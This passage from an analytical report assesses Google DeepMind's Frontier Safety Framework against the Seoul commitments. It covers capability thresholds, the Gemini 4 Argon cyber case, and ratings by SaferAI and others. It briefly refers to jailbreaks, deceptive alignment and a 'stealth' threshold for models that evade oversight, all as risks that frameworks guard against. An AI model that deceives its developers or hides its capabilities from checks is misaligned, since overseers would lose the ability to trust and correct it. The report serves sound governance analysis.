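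The Seoul pledge covers both development and deployment. Version 3.1 comes close to meeting the deployment part, although it doesn't define acceptable risk, but it hardly addresses development. A public commitment is meant to let others know in advance when the company would stop a dangerous project, even though Google could stop one without a written clause.

### The allowance for rivals' weaker safeguards

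When Google judges residual risk from misuse, it may consider what other companies have already released. If a rival's public model has reached the same CCL and has less effective safeguards, Google reasons that releasing its own model is less likely to materially increase risk.

Suppose, with invented figures, that criminals using a rival's poorly protected model have a 5 per cent chance per year of causing a severe attack, and that Google's release would raise this to 5.2 per cent. Google might accept the extra 0.2 percentage points. If ten developers each made the same calculation and added the same amount, the total would reach 7 per cent, although no single release looked important. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep".

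A good argument for the allowance is that withholding a model does little for safety if criminals can already use an equivalent one, and a fixed standard could handicap careful companies while careless ones carried on. But the allowance measures how much Google adds to a danger, and commitment II concerns whether the danger is intolerable. In the example, the original 5 per cent may already be intolerable, in which case the allowance would make it easier to release another dangerous model when the situation was worst.

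Other companies attached conditions to similar allowances. The Frontier Model Forum reported in June 2025 that OpenAI could relax its safeguards in response to a rival only if it confirmed that this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also had to acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Anthropic promised to remain more conservative than the rival, too. Version 3.1 of Google's framework has no equivalent conditions, so Google could use the allowance without announcing it.

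Google removed a broader escape clause. In version 2.0, it said that adopting the Framework's protocols at all "may depend" on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 say only that some mitigations won't protect society effectively unless the whole industry uses them.

### Outside input, explanations and examples

Google's best evidence of outside input is in the acknowledgements to version 2.0, where it thanks the UK AI Safety Institute, METR, Apollo Research, Redwood Research and several policy centres. The Institute is a government body, but not part of Google's home government. Google doesn't say there what any of these organisations advised or whether their advice concerned the thresholds. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 list no outside contributors. Google rewrote most of the CCLs in version 3.0, so whatever the earlier advisers contributed went largely into wording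 it no longer uses.

Since version 1.0, Google has mainly given reasons for its recommended security levels and left the thresholds themselves largely unexplained. In version 3.1, it argues that harmful manipulation doesn't warrant very costly security because the harm would develop relatively slowly and society could defend itself. This doesn't explain how much persuasion would be too much.

Google may now be using its model reports to describe the "reference scenarios" that replaced version 2.0's examples, since the Argon report has a section on threat models for each misuse domain. Those sections could supply the situations that commitment II calls for if Google also identified which ones it would consider intolerable.

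### A model near the cyber CCL

Google does not appear to have declared that any Gemini model has reached a CCL. It has come closest in cyber, where Gemini 3 Pro reached the alert threshold in 2025. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also reached that threshold, according to the model card that ConductAtlas quotes. Google concluded that neither model provided the uplift required for the CCL. Google has also added safeguards without announcing that a model had reached a CCL. Help Net Security's *Google’s Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber becomes a vulnerability hunter* (2026) reported that Gemini 3.6 Flash came with enhanced protections against CBRN and cyber misuse.

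Gemini 4 Argon is a harder case because Google could not rule out that it was approaching the cyber CCL. Under version 3.1, Google first assesses the model against its cyber threat scenarios, using extra tools and computing power to try to draw out its full abilities. If the model reaches the alert threshold, Google prepares a response plan.

If Google concludes that Argon is below the cyber CCL, its cyber risk automatically counts as acceptable for further development and release under the acceptance rules, and Google needs no safety case. If Google concludes that Argon has reached the CCL, it must assess the residual risk, write a safety case and obtain internal approval before external deployment. It must also secure the weights at level 2+ or otherwise judge their protection adequate. The acceptance rules have no category for a model that might have reached the CCL.

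A small difference in judgement therefore changes Google's obligations a great deal, and that judgement is hard to make for cyber risks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) says that setting and evaluating thresholds for advanced cyber risks can be challenging. "Approaching" a CCL presumably means that a model hasn't reached it, which would put Argon in the first category, though a cautious company would place it in the second.

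Google acted cautiously. Its report includes tests of how well its safeguards cover cyber misuse and withstand jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions. The company also limited the first release to trusted cyber defenders in its Fairwind Program. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) described their access as free of guardrails, so for these users the main protection is Google's choice of whom to admit. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google's new AI model* reported that paying customers would get access next, followed by a wider release, and that Google was still working on the guardrails.

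This staged release resembles the hold on deployment that versions 1.0 and 2.0 mentioned, and is good evidence that Google can show restraint without a halting clause. But if Google placed Argon below the CCL, version 3.1 did not require it to delay the wider release. The Framework's deployment rules also would not have stopped Google from training Argon further in the meantime. If a rival released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards before Argon became widely available, Google could count that in favour of its own release.

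## What outside raters concluded

Outside raters have mostly criticised Google's thresholds as vague, but they did not all apply the same standard. The Midas Project, a watchdog non-profit, asked whether companies had done what they promised at Seoul. SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, compared the companies' frameworks with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company could keep its Seoul promises and still do badly in SaferAI's ratings, because commitment II requires much less than those industries do.

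### Whether Google kept its promise

On 19 February 2025, nine days after the deadline for the companies' policies, The Midas Project (2025) reported that ten of the sixteen original signatories, including Meta, xAI and Mistral AI, had not publicly fulfilled every component of the commitments. It gave six companies an F and gave Anthropic the highest grade, a B-.

The group's announcement gives neither Google's grade nor the full list of ten, so we can infer only that Google got a B- at best. The group credits Google, along with OpenAI and Anthropic, with addressing specific serious risks, including biological weapons, cyber attacks, model autonomy and deceptive alignment (a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims). This suggests that the group was judging version 2.0, then two weeks old, because Google had left deception for later work in version 1.0.

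The Midas Project criticised all the companies' thresholds, including Google's, as vague and not comprehensive. This criticism does not amount to a finding that Google broke its promise. If ten companies fell short on some component, the other six presumably did not, even though the group called their thresholds vague too. It therefore seems to have accepted that a company can keep the promise with poorly defined thresholds. This is a fair reading of commitment II, which, in the text AGORA reproduces, requires thresholds for intolerable risk but does not require numbers.

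SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) also credited Google with keeping its Seoul promise to publish a framework. It selected twelve companies, including Google, because they had done so. Google's low marks therefore concern what its Framework contains.

### How SaferAI scores a threshold

SaferAI rates frameworks on 65 criteria in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the process. Its researchers score each criterion from 0 to 100 per cent. A score of 10 means the framework barely mentions the criterion, and 50 means it covers the criterion moderately well but with important gaps. Firm commitments such as "we will" score higher than tentative ones such as "we may consider".

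SaferAI puts thresholds in its group on risk analysis and evaluation, which starts from a company's *risk tolerance*, the most risk it will accept. Ideally, the company states this as a probability and a severity over some period. One of SaferAI's examples is a less than 1 per cent chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage.

The company then needs two kinds of measurable trigger. A *key risk indicator* measures the danger, usually through the model's capabilities, and a *key control indicator* measures how well the safeguards work. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company worries about models that can complete 60 per cent of a set of expert hacking tasks. It could require that fewer than 1 in 100 jailbreak attempts succeed against any such model. It would then have to model how attacks unfold to show that this requirement keeps the yearly risk below 1 per cent. If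 it couldn't meet the requirement, it would have to stop development or deployment until it could.

In these terms, a CCL is a threshold on a key risk indicator, and the security level Google recommends for it is a threshold on a key control indicator. The table shows how SaferAI scored version 3.0 on the main links in this chain.

| What SaferAI looks for | Google | Highest of the twelve |
|---|---|---|
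| Risk tolerance described at least in words | 10% | 75% |
| Risk tolerance with probabilities attached | 0% | 10% |
| Risk tolerance as a numerical probability and severity | 0% | 0% |
| Public or regulatory guidance on the tolerance | 10% | 10% |
| Capability thresholds defined in words | 25% | 50% |
| Capability thresholds defined in numbers | 10% | 25% |
| Matching security standard, in words | 75% | 90% |
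| Matching security standard, in numbers | 50% | 50% |
| Reasons why the paired thresholds keep risk within the tolerance | 50% | 50% |
| Rule for halting work if safeguards fall short | 25% or less | 50% |

Google did well on security because it uses RAND's security levels and gives reasons for each. It did badly on risk tolerance because it ties its CCLs to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining those terms, as Stelling and colleagues point out.

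Google could fairly reply that nobody yet knows how to estimate the probability of such events reliably. SaferAI's results partly support this. A company that combined the best marks earned by any of the twelve would score 75 per cent on governance but only 28 per cent on risk analysis and evaluation. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could borrow governance practices from banks and airlines, but that the methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet.

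But this doesn't excuse the 10 per cent score in the first row, because that criterion requires no probabilities. Meta scored 75 per cent on it by describing the outcomes it wants to prevent in each area, such as widespread economic damage from automated fraud and scams. xAI scored 50 per cent, partly for specifying more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack.

Google's score of 50 per cent for justifying its paired thresholds is harder to interpret. Stelling and colleagues gave it for the reasoning behind the security levels, such as the argument that someone who stole a model good at AI research could use it to build more powerful ones. But the criterion is whether the safeguards keep risk below the company's tolerance, and Google hasn't stated a tolerance. The raters also conclude that no company has shown that its safeguards do this, so the score reflects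 Google's reasoning and doesn't show that its thresholds are set at the right levels.

Google scored 20 per cent overall, which put it fifth. The median was 18 per cent, and Anthropic and OpenAI led with 34 and 33 per cent. Meta scored one point more than Google, and Stelling and colleagues attribute the gap partly to Google's heavier use of discretionary wording. Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder, had given a similar explanation in July 2025, when Google's overall score was also 20 per cent. He said the company did some good safety research but made few solid commitments in its policies.

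A one-point gap means little. The paper's main tables give Google 21 per cent for risk analysis and evaluation, but a detailed appendix table gives 18. A single judgement could account for the difference, since raising the mark for justifying paired thresholds by one step, from 25 to 50 per cent, would add about three points to that group. According to Stelling and colleagues, another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, also gives Google 20 per cent overall but gives Meta only 5. Other ratings count things such as safety research and model cards, so the matching scores for Google don't confirm each other.

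SaferAI's method also has limits that matter for thresholds. It checks whether a framework contains a commitment, so a company could score well even if its capability threshold were too high to catch a dangerous model. It covers only the frameworks, so it would miss a precise definition of "severe" that Google's staff used internally or published in a model report. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They argue that companies should make these commitments public, which is reasonable if outsiders are to hold companies to their thresholds.

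### Whether version 3.0 made the thresholds worse

SaferAI first rated Google in October 2024, when only version 1.0 of the framework existed. The 2024 ratings drew on all of a company's public documents, including research papers, so they aren't comparable with the later ones.

The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), a July 2025 table of marks on SaferAI's criteria, predates version 3.0. It gives Google 31 per cent for risk analysis and evaluation, including a mark of 3 per cent for setting a risk tolerance. Version 3.0 received 21 and 4 per cent respectively. Because the mark for tolerance rose slightly, the whole fall came from the triggers and safeguards.

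The extra point for tolerance came from the row on public or regulatory guidance. Stelling and colleagues gave Google 10 per cent there because it said its CCLs are informed by relevant research and information shared through industry forums. The score was generous, because neither source is a public consultation or advice from a regulator.

Stelling and colleagues say that several changes in version 3.0 lowered Google's marks, including the vaguer CCL definitions and the allowance for rivals' weaker safeguards. They also found that Google had loosened its promise to keep safety cases up to date. In version 2.0, Google said it *would* update a safety case through red-teaming and revisions to its threat models, but in version 3.0 it said it *may* do so if monitoring after release makes this necessary. It also dropped the list of evidence that this monitoring would draw on, such as misuse incidents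 and continued testing. Updates matter because an acceptable risk can become unacceptable after release, for instance when attackers find a new jailbreak.

The marks themselves are weak evidence that the thresholds got worse. All five companies in the July table scored lower for risk analysis and evaluation in the later paper:

| Company | July 2025 | Later paper | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
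| Google DeepMind | 31% | 21% | −10 |
| xAI | 31% | 21% | −10 |
| Meta | 36% | 27% | −9 |
| OpenAI | 34% | 28% | −6 |
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | −5 |

According to Stelling and colleagues, only Google and xAI updated their frameworks during the analysis, but Meta's score fell almost as much as Google's. SaferAI says it keeps its methodology fixed, but its researchers probably applied the criteria more strictly the second time. It is therefore hard to tell how much of Google's drop came from the new wording in its framework.

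Stelling and colleagues say that the new CCL wording weakened Google's mark for describing its risk tolerance, but that mark was 10 per cent both times on SaferAI's scale. The only lower mark available is 0, so the scale could hardly register the change, and the comparison of the wording is better evidence than the scores.

Parts of the paper may also be out of date. Its summary of Google's strengths still includes the three named safety councils, which Google removed in version 3.0 according to the paper's own list of changes.

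The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that publishes an AI Safety Index, is only a partial check on SaferAI because its summer 2025 report included SaferAI's framework grades, as the institute's *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* explains. *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) gave Google a D+ for its safety framework. The grade rose to C+ in the institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025) that December, after version 3.0 of the framework came out, while SaferAI's overall mark for Google stayed at 20 per cent. These grades cover the whole framework and are weak evidence about the thresholds.

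The complaint about thresholds also applies to OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute's later *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) advised the company to make its thresholds measurable and externally enforceable, even though SaferAI had ranked it first for risk analysis and evaluation. The index credited Google with adding manipulation and misalignment to the Framework.

### What a reviewer made of version 3.1

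SaferAI's marks don't cover version 3.1, which Google published three weeks after Stelling and colleagues last revised their paper on 26 March 2026. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review in the Frontier Risk newsletter, assesses the current version but gives no score. Its author does not speak for GovAI.

The author calls the update a meaningful improvement, mainly because the TCLs make Google assess and mitigate some risks before they become severe, and recommends that other companies consider something similar. The TCLs also partly address a complaint from SaferAI. Stelling and colleagues had given Google only 25 per cent for defining its capability thresholds in words, because it mostly used a single level for each risk while Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta used tiers. Google now has a lower tier for CBRN and, more loosely, for misalignment, but not for cyber attacks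 or manipulation. The new tiers might earn Google a better mark for capability thresholds, but probably not for risk tolerance, since it still hasn't defined "severe".

The assessment's main criticism is that the Framework relies on Google's internal judgement. Google says it may involve external parties "as needed", but doesn't say when, what role they would have or what information they would receive. Anthropic, by contrast, has said it will seek outside review of its risk reports under certain conditions. Google also doesn't explain who can block a deployment or what happens when its teams disagree.

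*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* also criticizes the stealth TCL, arguably the most important one to get right, because Google does not say which tests would show that a model has reached it. It adds that Google could better justify its choice of TCLs and CCLs. Doing so would be good risk management and would also follow commitment II of the Seoul text, which says that companies should explain how they decided on their thresholds.

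The two standards overlap less on outside involvement. Under Commitment II, companies should get input from trusted actors when defining their thresholds. The review gives more weight to whether outsiders check Google's work afterwards. Such checks would be useful, but that part of the pledge doesn't require them.

Google does not appear to have replied publicly to the Midas Project, SaferAI or the newsletter. When it said in August 2025 that it was meeting its Seoul commitments, it did not address the criticism of its thresholds.
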